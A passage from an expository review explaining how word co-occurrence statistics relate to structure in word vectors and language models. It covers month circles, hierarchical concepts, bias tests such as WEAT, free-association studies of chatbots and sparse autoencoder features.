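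The slow wave is strongest, giving a circle in calendar order, only when scores fall steadily as the distance grows. If opposite seasons scored 0.4 and adjacent ones 0, the scores would still depend only on distance, but the alternating number would separate the seasons more than either axis of the circle. The main division in a plot would then put winter with summer.

Month scores in Wikipedia fall roughly exponentially. For closely spaced dates, the size of the wave with n cycles a year is then

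size = √[2s / (1 + s²π²n²)]

where s sets how slowly the scores fall, on a scale where a year has length 2. If s is 1, the wave with two cycles a year is 52% as large as the one with a single cycle, and the wave with three cycles is 35% as large. A flat plot shows only the two directions along which the vectors differ most, so it contains the circle and leaves out the smaller waves.

### The same shapes in Wikipedia counts and in Gemma

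Karkada and colleagues took their counts from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, with 2.72 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted words up to 16 places to each side, giving an adjacent word 16 times the weight of one 16 places away. They calculated word vectors directly from the table of scores instead of running word2vec. The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

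These vectors compress the table of pair counts, so they were almost certain to form a circle once the counts had the right symmetry. A transformer is a harder test because it is trained to predict the next token and is never given such a table. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, sentences such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The activations for the months also formed a circle.

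They found related shapes for other concepts. The years from 1700 to 2020 lie along an open, rippled curve in both the word vectors and Gemma 2 2B. In the word vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles about the wars break the rule that only the distance between years matters. For the American states, the strongest patterns change slowly across the map. This was true of the word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller Google model that turns a whole text into one vector.

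Some of the similarities in Gemma come from how it splits text into tokens rather than from meaning. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. Among the states, the strongest pattern mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their maps. Someone who listed the nearest neighbours of 1835 in Gemma could easily mistake this token effect for an association between centuries.

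The simplest version of the theory also assumes that a single set of vectors can reproduce the table exactly, but about half of the patterns in the Wikipedia table are ones that no such set can reproduce. The theory still predicts the relative sizes of the waves well, though usually not their absolute sizes.

Karkada and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations without changing them, so none of this establishes that Gemma uses the circle. They cite other studies in which models did use such shapes, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

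### Erasing the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the scores between months. They set each of those scores to zero, the chance level, left the rest of the table unchanged, and calculated new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the original scores.

The missing information could be recovered from how often each month occurs with words other than months. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Two months at the same time of year occur with many of the same words, so their vectors are similar even when the table has no direct link between them. The zeros in the erased block could have been reproduced exactly if the vectors had as many dimensions as there were words. Because they had only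 1,000, they mostly reflected patterns that run through the whole table, and the erased block was just 144 of its 625 million cells.

Karkada and colleagues tested this with very small tables. When they kept the scores between months at zero, adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't recover it. In a further test, the error shrank as they added more words, and shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They had chosen the seasonal words by how closely the words' vectors followed the yearly cycle of the months, so the test shows that a few well-chosen words are enough, but it doesn't show which words matter most in the full table.

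A strong link between two word vectors is therefore poor evidence that the words occur together in text. However, the paper's abstract describes the change as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, while the experiment edited cells in the finished table. Deleting sentences would also have changed the counts of every other word in them. Nobody retrained Gemma on altered text, so the result applies directly only to word vectors.

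### From organisms to birds and fish

The months differ along one scale, the time of year, but many other concepts form a hierarchy. Owls, for example, are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same reasoning to such hierarchies. They took theirs from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general and more specific ones, and measured the distance between two words by the number of links between them.

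Nava and Wyart also counted words in English Wikipedia with a window of 16 words, but they weighted each word by 16 divided by its distance. A word eight places away gets a weight of 2, compared with 9 in the scheme Karkada and colleagues used, so close neighbours matter more. Before counting, Nava and Wyart removed every word that was not a noun in WordNet, so their window covers a longer stretch of the original text, often more than one sentence.

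On average, the score fell by about 71% with each step through the hierarchy. On the fitted curve, a word scores 1.97 with itself, 0.57 with a word one step away and 0.17 with a word two steps away. Individual pairs vary a lot around these averages, and the theory doesn't account for that variation.

The prediction concerns which differences between words take up most of the vectors. For a tree with seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), the fitted curve gives the following strengths for the four strongest patterns:

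| Pattern | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.5 |
| Plants against animals | 2.7 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |

The broad division between plants and animals is stronger than the narrower ones because more words contribute to it. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" all score higher with each other than with "animal", "bird" and "fish", and these differences add up. Only two words contribute to the division between bird and fish. Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from coarse to fine, holds for any regular tree in which scores fall with distance. Vectors with few dimensions should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

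To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and measured how well the strongest patterns in a model's vectors matched those in the theory. The match was clearly better than with shuffled words, both for word vectors calculated from the counts and for the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. It was much weaker, though still better than with shuffled words, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The rows of the unembedding matrix are fixed, much like word vectors. In the middle layers, the model has already begun to process the text, and the vectors contain much besides the identity of the word. (The prompts in that test were single words such as "Animal", with no sentence around them.)

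The result weakens an earlier argument about how models represent categories. Park and colleagues argued that a model should be able to change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal", so the direction that separates birds from other animals should be at right angles to the direction for animals. In Gemma, it nearly is. But Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they built from the fitted curve, without a language model. The angles in Gemma are therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

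### Learning to connect a scene with a word

The evidence so far compares word counts with fully trained models. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the relationship during training and found that counts explained less and less of what their transformers learned.

The study used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes about what was happening in the room. It gave each word in the notes a different token from the same word in speech. The "book" in a note and the "book" a child says therefore started out unrelated, and a model could connect them only by learning from the transcripts. The study calls this connection *grounding*, though both the notes and the speech are text in this experiment.

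For the test, a model read a note such as "asked for a new book" followed by the start of a child's sentence, "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured the model's *surprisal* at the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They then replaced the book in the note with a toy or another object and measured again. The grounding gain is the average difference:

gain = log p("book" | note with a book) − log p("book" | note with another object)

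This measure of association in outputs has the same form as the PMI-style score from a model's own probabilities, with mismatched notes as the neutral prompt. Wu and colleagues calculated it for 100 common nouns, using 10 note-sentence pairs and 99 replacement nouns for each.

They also counted how many 512-token chunks of training text contained both forms of each noun. At each stage of training, they fitted a straight line between the logarithm of this count and the gain. The quality of the fit is R², the share of the variation in gain among the 100 nouns that the counts account for. It is 1 if the counts predict the gains perfectly and 0 if they are no help. Wu and colleagues plot R² as a curve over training, next to the gain:

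| Type of model | R² over training | Grounding gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | rises sharply, then falls | keeps growing |
| Mamba-2 | rises sharply, then falls | keeps growing |
| LSTM | keeps rising | stays small |

An LSTM is an older network that reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state. Mamba-2 is a newer design that also carries a state forward. According to Wu and colleagues, the LSTM learns the co-occurrence but cannot retrieve the object in the note when it has to predict the spoken word. So in the LSTM, counts came to predict the differences among nouns quite well, but the link itself remained too weak to be of much use.

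The early rise in R² agrees with studies cited by Karkada and colleagues, in which language models learned simple pair statistics before more complicated ones. Wu and colleagues take the later fall as evidence that the models had moved beyond co-occurrence. That may be right, but R² could also fall when every gain comes from co-occurrence, because it measures only how well the counts predict differences between nouns. If a transformer learns the common nouns first and the rarer ones catch up, the counts will stop predicting which noun has the larger gain. All 100 nouns occurred at least 100 times in each form, so even the rarer ones had time to catch up.

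The count is also crude because it weights two words 500 tokens apart the same as two adjacent words and, unlike PMI, doesn't adjust for how common each word is. A better count might have kept R² higher for longer.

Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention on a 12-layer transformer. They looked for attention heads that carry information from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, each test sentence had about seven such heads, mostly in the middle layers. Setting the output of these heads to zero raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. If surprisal is measured in natural logarithms, the probability of the right word fell by more than half. Zeroing the same number of random heads left surprisal at 4.76. So the model uses these heads to get from the object to the word, which counting word pairs could not have shown.

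When Wu and colleagues replaced the notes with photographs, the pattern also appeared, though somewhat more weakly. R² again peaked early and fell while the gain grew.

### Context, word order and composition

Pair counts predict the rough layout of a set of related words, at least when each word has one meaning, but "May" is both a month and a verb. Karkada and colleagues converted their text to lower case, so both meanings shared one word vector, which fell out of line with the other months. They left it out when they calculated the axes of their main plot. When Gemma 2 2B received only the month's name, "May" was similarly out of place in every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers. The counts can account for a word's initial position, but the rest of the sentence determines its final one. Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by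 giving each noun a single sense and discarding unclear cases, so their results don't cover ambiguous words.

Neither of these count tables records word order. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" add the same pairs, apart from small differences in distance weights. Church and Hanks kept the order in their counts, but even ordered pair counts would not show who treated whom in a particular sentence.

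How words combine is even harder to recover from word pairs. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context was unique and had exactly one correct next token. In the simplest language, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" was always followed by the single token "red circle". Contexts with different answers never shared a next token, so the models could not group them by what followed. Even so, early in training the models represented red circles as closer to red squares than to blue stars.

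Pair counts could still explain that result, because "dark red" occurs with both "red circle" and "red square". Zhao and colleagues found the same early grouping in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors regardless of their order.

Another of their languages is a better test. Each sentence has a tree structure, marked by brackets, that determines which earlier word's category the last word must share. Moving the brackets can change the required category even when the words and their order stay the same, so counts of word pairs cannot identify the right earlier word. The transformers still grouped sentences by that word's category.

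In all three languages the grouping weakened with further training, generally more in the larger models, as the representations shifted towards reflecting only the exact next token. The shift was incomplete in the two more complicated languages, and faint groups remained at the end of training in the one with brackets. By then the models had trained on the same 800 to 10,000 examples, depending on the language, up to 10,000 times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether grouping weakens in them too.

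## Psychological association tests on word vectors and chatbots

Researchers have adapted two psychological tests of association for use on machines. One is free association, the cue-and-response method that Church and Hanks wanted to replace with counting. The other is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person links the concepts.

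### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosines between word vectors in place of reaction times. *Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, with the first author's name shortened to Caliskan.

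The test needs two lists of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word gets a score:

score = mean cosine with the pleasant words − mean cosine with the unpleasant words

The effect size compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean score of flowers − mean score of insects) / standard deviation of all the scores

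Here is a small example with invented cosines:

| Target word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| daisy | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| poppy | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| bee | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| wasp | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| flea | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.13 and the insects −0.09, a difference of 0.22. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.14, so the effect size is about 1.6, where the maximum possible is 2.

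A permutation test then estimates how often a random division of the same words would give a larger difference. There are 20 ways to divide six words into a first and a second group of three. Only one, which swaps "poppy" and "bee", gives a larger difference than the real division, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

The real test used 25 flowers, 25 insects and the same pleasant and unpleasant words as the 1998 study. The vectors came from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50, with a p-value below one in ten million. The effect size in the original IAT, with 32 people, was 1.35.

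Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested gender associations using eight male and eight female first names as targets, with eight career words ("salary", "office") and eight family words ("wedding", "cousins") as attributes. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The corresponding IAT, which 38,797 people completed online, had an effect size of 0.72.

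The two effect sizes are not on the same scale, because the variation in the IAT is between people and the variation in WEAT is between words. The larger WEAT value therefore doesn't mean that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people. WEAT's effect size is also a poor measure of how strong an association is. Dividing every score in the table above by ten would leave the effect size and the p-value unchanged. A value near 2 means that the two lists' scores hardly overlap, even if the cosines differ by a tiny amount.

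A high score also does not show that the association is false. In a variant of the test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics for 2015. The researchers call any such regularity a "bias" and only the harmful ones "prejudice", and they argue that no algorithm can tell the two apart without knowledge of society.

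### Word lists and word frequency

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists from the earlier psychological studies, which protected them from the charge of picking words to get the result they wanted. But a test can only find the biases that its lists cover. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who doesn't think to test for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes generating the tests automatically from the vectors, and reports that in a crowdsourced study the biases found this way largely matched human stereotypes.

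Some of the listed words are also ambiguous, just as "May" is in a list of months. "Rose" can be the past tense of "rise", and "cricket" can be a game. A few such words probably don't matter much in a list of 25, but they matter more in a list of eight.

Short word lists also make the permutation test weak. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measured the gender association of occupations with word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, using eight male and eight female words. When they shuffled those 16 words between the two lists, only the two strongest female associations differed significantly from zero.

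Word frequency is a subtler problem. A rare word's vector is learned from few passages, so its cosines are unreliable. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names from a test of racial bias because the names were too rare in the web text. Frequency may also bias results systematically. If common words have similar vectors partly because they are common, a common target word will be closer to whichever attribute list has more common words. "His" is far more frequent than "hers" in most text, so a job title could appear male partly because people mention the job often. Researchers can check for this by comparing words of similar frequency.

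According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved mathematically in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so readers should take its results "with a grain of salt".

### Measuring bias with counts

Valentini and colleagues proposed going back to PMI. Their measure for a word such as "nurse" is its PMI with a list of female words minus its PMI with a list of male words. The word's overall frequency appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves:

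bias = ln [p(nurse | near a female word) / p(nurse | near a male word)]

In Wikipedia, this measure was 1.32 for "nurse". Since e^1.32 is about 3.7, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one. A cosine can't be interpreted this directly. Readers can also check the figure by looking up the passages behind it.

The counts also give a margin of error. Suppose "nurse" appears 373 times in a million words near female words and 100 times in a million words near male words. The standard error of the bias is approximately √(1/373 + 1/100), or 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 3.0 to 4.7. With a tenth of the text and counts of 37 and 10, the interval runs from 1.8 to 7.4. With this method, rarer words have wider confidence intervals.

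By this method, most occupations had a significant bias, compared with two under the permutation test. Valentini and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the tests deal with different kinds of chance. The permutation test shuffles the gendered words to show whether the result depends on the researcher's choice of words, while the confidence interval shows whether it depends on which passages happened to be in the corpus. In a large corpus, almost any difference will be significant by the confidence interval. The interval is also probably too narrow, because one article about a nurse may contain "she" a dozen times and the formula treats these as independent observations.

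PMI and word vectors predicted the percentage of women in an occupation about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. PMI only captures direct co-occurrence, so it misses links that run through synonyms unless the researcher adds those synonyms to the word lists. Word vectors capture these second-order links, and Valentini and colleagues cite evidence that they contribute substantially to WEAT scores. A high WEAT score therefore doesn't show that the words themselves appear together.

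### Antonym axes in current models

Researchers can apply similar measures to the embedding matrix of a current language model. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether the associations in that matrix resemble people's associations. They studied Google's Gemma 3 models in detail and repeated the analysis on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights.

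For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise, they took ten pairs of antonyms. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length, and averaged them to get an axis. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and the axis. This is nearly the same calculation as WEAT's, because subtracting a word's mean cosine with one list from its mean cosine with another amounts to comparing the word with the difference between the lists' average directions.

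The human data came from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. For the 301 words that are single tokens in the models, the correlation between the ratings and the scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues consider this a strong match, given how noisy such ratings are. The models' scores account for about half the variation in human ratings on the best scales and about a tenth on the worst.

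The scales overlapped considerably. In the 1950s, psychologists had found that people's ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues tested for a similar pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the few combined scales that preserve the most variation. Three combined scales captured between 40% and 55% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with about 11% if the 28 original scales had been unrelated. The strongest was again good or bad. The second was closer to vividness than to strength, with "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other. The third was roughly active or passive.

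When two axes overlap, moving a word's vector along one can also change the model's answers about the other. In one test, Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and then asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or with "cruel". "Kind" became more probable. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two axes, reaching an average of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. General disruption from editing the vector can't easily explain this pattern, because it would also affect pairs whose axes are nearly at right angles.

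One could try to remove the overlap by rescaling the vectors so that their main directions of variation become independent. When Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. People seem to partly mean "good" when they say "kind", so a direction for "kind" measures it less well once "good" has been removed.

### Free association in people and chatbots

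Axes and cosines require access to a model's weights, but free association needs only a prompt. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* describes a dataset that copies the design of a human survey, the Small World of Words. In that survey, 100 people gave up to three responses to each cue, so each model received every prompt 100 times.

After cleaning, 11,545 cues remained. The researchers built a network from each set of answers by linking each cue to its responses and discarding links that occurred only once.

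| Source of answers | Distinct responses | Human links missing from the model's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 116,640 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 105,367 | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 41,369 | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15,275 | 84% |

The last column covers only words that appear in both networks. A second group of 100 people wouldn't give exactly the same answers as the first, so a missing link isn't necessarily an error by the model. A large number of distinct responses isn't necessarily a good sign, because some are junk. Mistral, for example, gave "input" and "output" far more often than people did, apparently repeating words from the prompt.

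To validate the networks, the researchers used an experiment in which people decide whether a string of letters is a real word. People recognise "coral" faster after seeing "reef" than after "snob". The researchers simulated this by placing activation on the first word and letting it spread along the links for a number of steps. People had recognised the second word faster when more activation reached it in the simulation. The correlation between activation and recognition time was −0.63 for the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 for the models' networks. The test was easy, with 50 target words and first words as different as "reef" and "snob", so it shows that the models' networks contain obvious associations but not that they match people's associations in detail.

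### How temperature changes the answers

Repeating a prompt is not equivalent to asking a hundred people, because how much the model's answers vary depends on the temperature setting, which was not reported for the dataset. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* repeated the procedure for 490 cues at four temperatures, using Qwen 2.5 32B instead of Claude, and analysed only the first response in each set of three.

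Of 100 people given the cue "beach", 47 answered "sand" first, and the group gave 30 different first answers. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered "sand" all 100 times.

The study measured *variability*, the number of distinct first answers per cue, and *typicality*, which reflects how popular the model's answers are among people. Suppose 50 people answer a cue with "sand", 30 with "sea", 10 with "sun" and 10 with "towel". Each answer was given by 25 people on average, with a standard deviation of 16.6, so "sand" scores (50 − 25) / 16.6, or 1.5, and "towel" scores −0.9. The average score across the 100 people is about 0.7, while a model that always answers "sand" averages 1.5. A model that scores higher than people is therefore more conventional than they are, not more like them.

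| Source of answers | Distinct answers per cue, temperature 0.3 | Distinct answers per cue, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 0.3 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 33.8 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 27.5 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.47 |

People gave 38.4 distinct answers per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. No setting matched people on both measures. Raising the temperature made the answers from Mistral and Llama more varied, but largely by adding ones that few people give.

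Mistral's responses were more varied than Llama's at every temperature, but in the earlier dataset Llama gave more than twice as many distinct responses as Mistral. Temperature may not be the only reason for this reversal, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the model versions and the number of responses counted. Still, the reversal makes it unsafe to conclude from either dataset that one model has a richer set of associations than another.

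*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* suggests that larger models behave more like a single typical person. But it compares only three models, each from a different company, so the effect of size is hard to separate from their other differences. All three had also been trained to follow instructions, and the paper doesn't test versions from before that training, so it can't show how much the training narrowed their answers.

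The same pattern appears with a different prompt and language. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) asked three models "What does the word X remind you of?" for 40 emotional words in Slovene. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the most answers with people, at 23%, while two groups of people typically share no more than 40%. The models rarely gave answers as odd as some of the human ones. One person answered "death" with "why are bananas yellow", and the paper's title comes from another person's response to "truth".

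The models' responses to negative words were also more negative than people's. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), people's responses to words like "pain" and "defeat" averaged 0.37, while the models' averaged between 0.25 and 0.29. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is because people often answer with an opposite, such as "life" for "death", and the models almost never do. If so, the difference comes from how the models do the task and doesn't necessarily mean that they represent pain as worse than people do.

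### Gender in free associations

*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* also uses the spreading simulation to measure gender stereotypes. The researchers activated words such as "woman" or "man" and measured how much activation reached 25 stereotypically female adjectives ("gentle", "nagging") and 25 stereotypically male ones ("dominant", "logical"). All four networks showed the stereotype. For the female adjectives, the effect size was 0.69 in people, 0.67 in Claude, 0.32 in Mistral and 0.15 in Llama. For the male adjectives, the effect in Llama was slightly larger than in people, and the effect in Mistral was again much smaller.

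Vintar and Javoršek cite an earlier study that seems to contradict the result for Mistral. In that study, the model's direct answers to "man" and "woman" were more stereotyped than people's, with "job, career, computer, work" for "man" and "makeup, hair, fashion, beauty" for "woman". Both findings may be right, because the simulated activation also spreads through the model's answers to thousands of other cues, which can be less stereotyped.

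*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* looked for a link between men and abstract concepts. It built a gender axis, much like an antonym axis, in each of 12 language models from pairs such as "he" and "she". The more abstract people rated a term, the closer it tended to be to the male end. The average correlation between concreteness and maleness was −0.17 for words and phrases together and −0.09 for single words alone. Controlling for word frequency left the single-word correlation essentially unchanged, so frequency doesn't explain it.

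The researchers then used the same axes to give every free-association response a gender score, and averaged the scores for each cue. More abstract cues drew more male responses, with average correlations of −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama, −0.18 for Claude and −0.14 for Mistral. Of the 60 correlations, 51 were negative and significant. The human answers in the second dataset are a cleaned copy of those in the first, so the nearly identical human figures for the two datasets are not a replication.

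The researchers conclude that people and models have both internalised the bias. They may be right, but there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The gender scores come from the 12 scoring models, not from the people or chatbots who gave the answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* found that abstract cues tend to draw abstract responses, with a correlation of 0.50 between the concreteness of cue and response. Abstract words already score as slightly more male on the axes, so people who answered abstract cues with abstract words, with no thought of gender, would produce a correlation in the same direction. Comparing only responses of equal concreteness would help to separate the two explanations.

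### Stated views and word associations

The IAT became popular because people may hold associations they wouldn't state or don't know they have. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that a WEAT score combines this implicit bias with explicit bias, since the vectors come from everything people wrote, including prejudice they expressed openly.

Researchers can compare a chatbot's answers to different kinds of prompt. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Bai and colleagues gave models a prompt version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which the model puts one of two names, such as a man's and a woman's, next to each word on a list. Models that pass explicit tests of bias still tended to pair the words with the names in stereotyped ways.

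Such a gap is plausible because developers train chatbots to give careful answers to direct questions about social groups, and a list of words to match with names doesn't look like one. Vintar and Javoršek suggest a similar explanation for why their models exaggerated emotion even though an earlier study had found ChatGPT's answers to questions less biased than people's.

A forced choice can make a weak association look strong. Suppose a model gives the man's name a probability of 51% after "salary" and the woman's name 49%. At a temperature near zero, it will choose the man's name every time, just as it would if the probability were 99%. The probabilities, where available, show this difference, so Kozlowski and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two antonyms instead of counting the model's choices.

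After chat training, the same model can pair "salary" with a man's name under one prompt and state that men and women are equally suited to careers under another. Both answers are outputs, so the pairing doesn't show the model's internal representation any more directly than the statement does. To find out which associations are active while the model writes either answer, researchers have to examine its activations.

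## Sparse features in a one-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction belongs to a *sparse feature*, and researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. They can list the passages on which the feature is most active, the tokens that it makes more probable, and the features whose directions are closest to its own. These lists measure different things and can give different results.

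### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation. For an activation x, the calculation is:

1. The encoder multiplies x by the feature's encoder weights, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives the feature's activation, f.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its f and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂.
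3. During training, a loss measures how badly the SAE did:

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × (sum of all f)

The first term punishes errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its strength. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the loss as small as possible over billions of activations. (Real SAEs also subtract a fixed vector from x at the start and add it back at the end.)

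In this invented example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features. The activation is (3, 4).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Bias | Encoder result | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bridge | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.5, 2.5) | −12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly right. But 3 × "bridge" plus 4 × "San Francisco" would also give (3, 4). If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the single feature and 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for the pair, so training favours the single, more specific feature.

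The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind systematically underestimate how active their features are. For example, lowering f from 5 to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.02.

The loss has no term for meaning, so a real SAE produces numbered features that a person or another model has to name afterwards. The loss has no term for the language model's output either, so a feature's effect on that output is an independent check on its name.

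This kind of decomposition was used on word vectors before it was used on chatbots. Murphy and colleagues published sparse word vectors in 2012, and in 2015 Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding, a closely related technique, to find structure in existing word vectors. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, but their dictionary had fewer features than the stream had dimensions, which is far too few if the superposition hypothesis is right. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and two co-authors trained an SAE with a larger dictionary on a one-layer transformer, and Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on this approach early.

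### An Arabic-script feature in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs on about 8 billion activations of those neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One feature in the one-layer model is active on text in Arabic script, which includes Persian and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues picked this feature and three others for close study because a simple program can recognise each one's concept in text, so these four are easier to test than most. A feature for fantasy games, for example, would be much harder.

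The program scores a string of text, s, by a log-likelihood ratio:

score = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

Despite its name, this measure is closer to PMI than to Dunning's log-likelihood ratio, because it doesn't grow with the amount of evidence. P(s) is the product of its tokens' relative frequencies in the training text.

For Arabic, the ratio simplifies to P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string made only of Arabic characters scores ln(1 / 0.0013), or 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the program replaces the 1 with one in 10 billion, and the score drops to −16.4. The score therefore takes one of these two values, except for tokens that encode only part of a character. For those, the researchers sampled occurrences of the token and counted how many were in Arabic text.

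The score is more useful for a feature that responds to DNA sequences. The program treats DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, so "AGT" has a probability of 1/64. If "AGT" were one in every million tokens overall, it would score 9.7. "CAT" is equally likely in DNA, but it is also an English word, and if it were one in every 10,000 tokens it would score only 5.1. Because of words like this, the researchers always scored at least two tokens together.

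#### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature is *specific* if the concept is usually present when the feature is active. Of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, 81% are in Arabic script. This share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so someone who read only the top-activating text would think the feature almost perfectly specific. Even the weakest activations are informative, since 25% is about 190 times the overall share of Arabic.

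Top-activating text is even more misleading for neurons, because many seem to have one meaning until you look at their weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled text from the whole range of activations. One author rated how well the samples for each feature or neuron fitted a single interpretation, without knowing which of the two they came from. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

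A feature is *sensitive* if it is usually active when the concept is present. The main Arabic feature is often inactive on the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the". A second Arabic feature was active in exactly the five places where the researchers noticed this inactivity. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature responds only to the second token, and a third feature responds to the first. Together, the features in the dictionary therefore cover Arabic script better than any one of them does.

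Correlation combines both properties in one number. Over 40 million tokens, the Arabic feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the yes-or-no version of the score. To check that the features weren't specific to one network, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for matching features.

| Feature | Correlation with the text score | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
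| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
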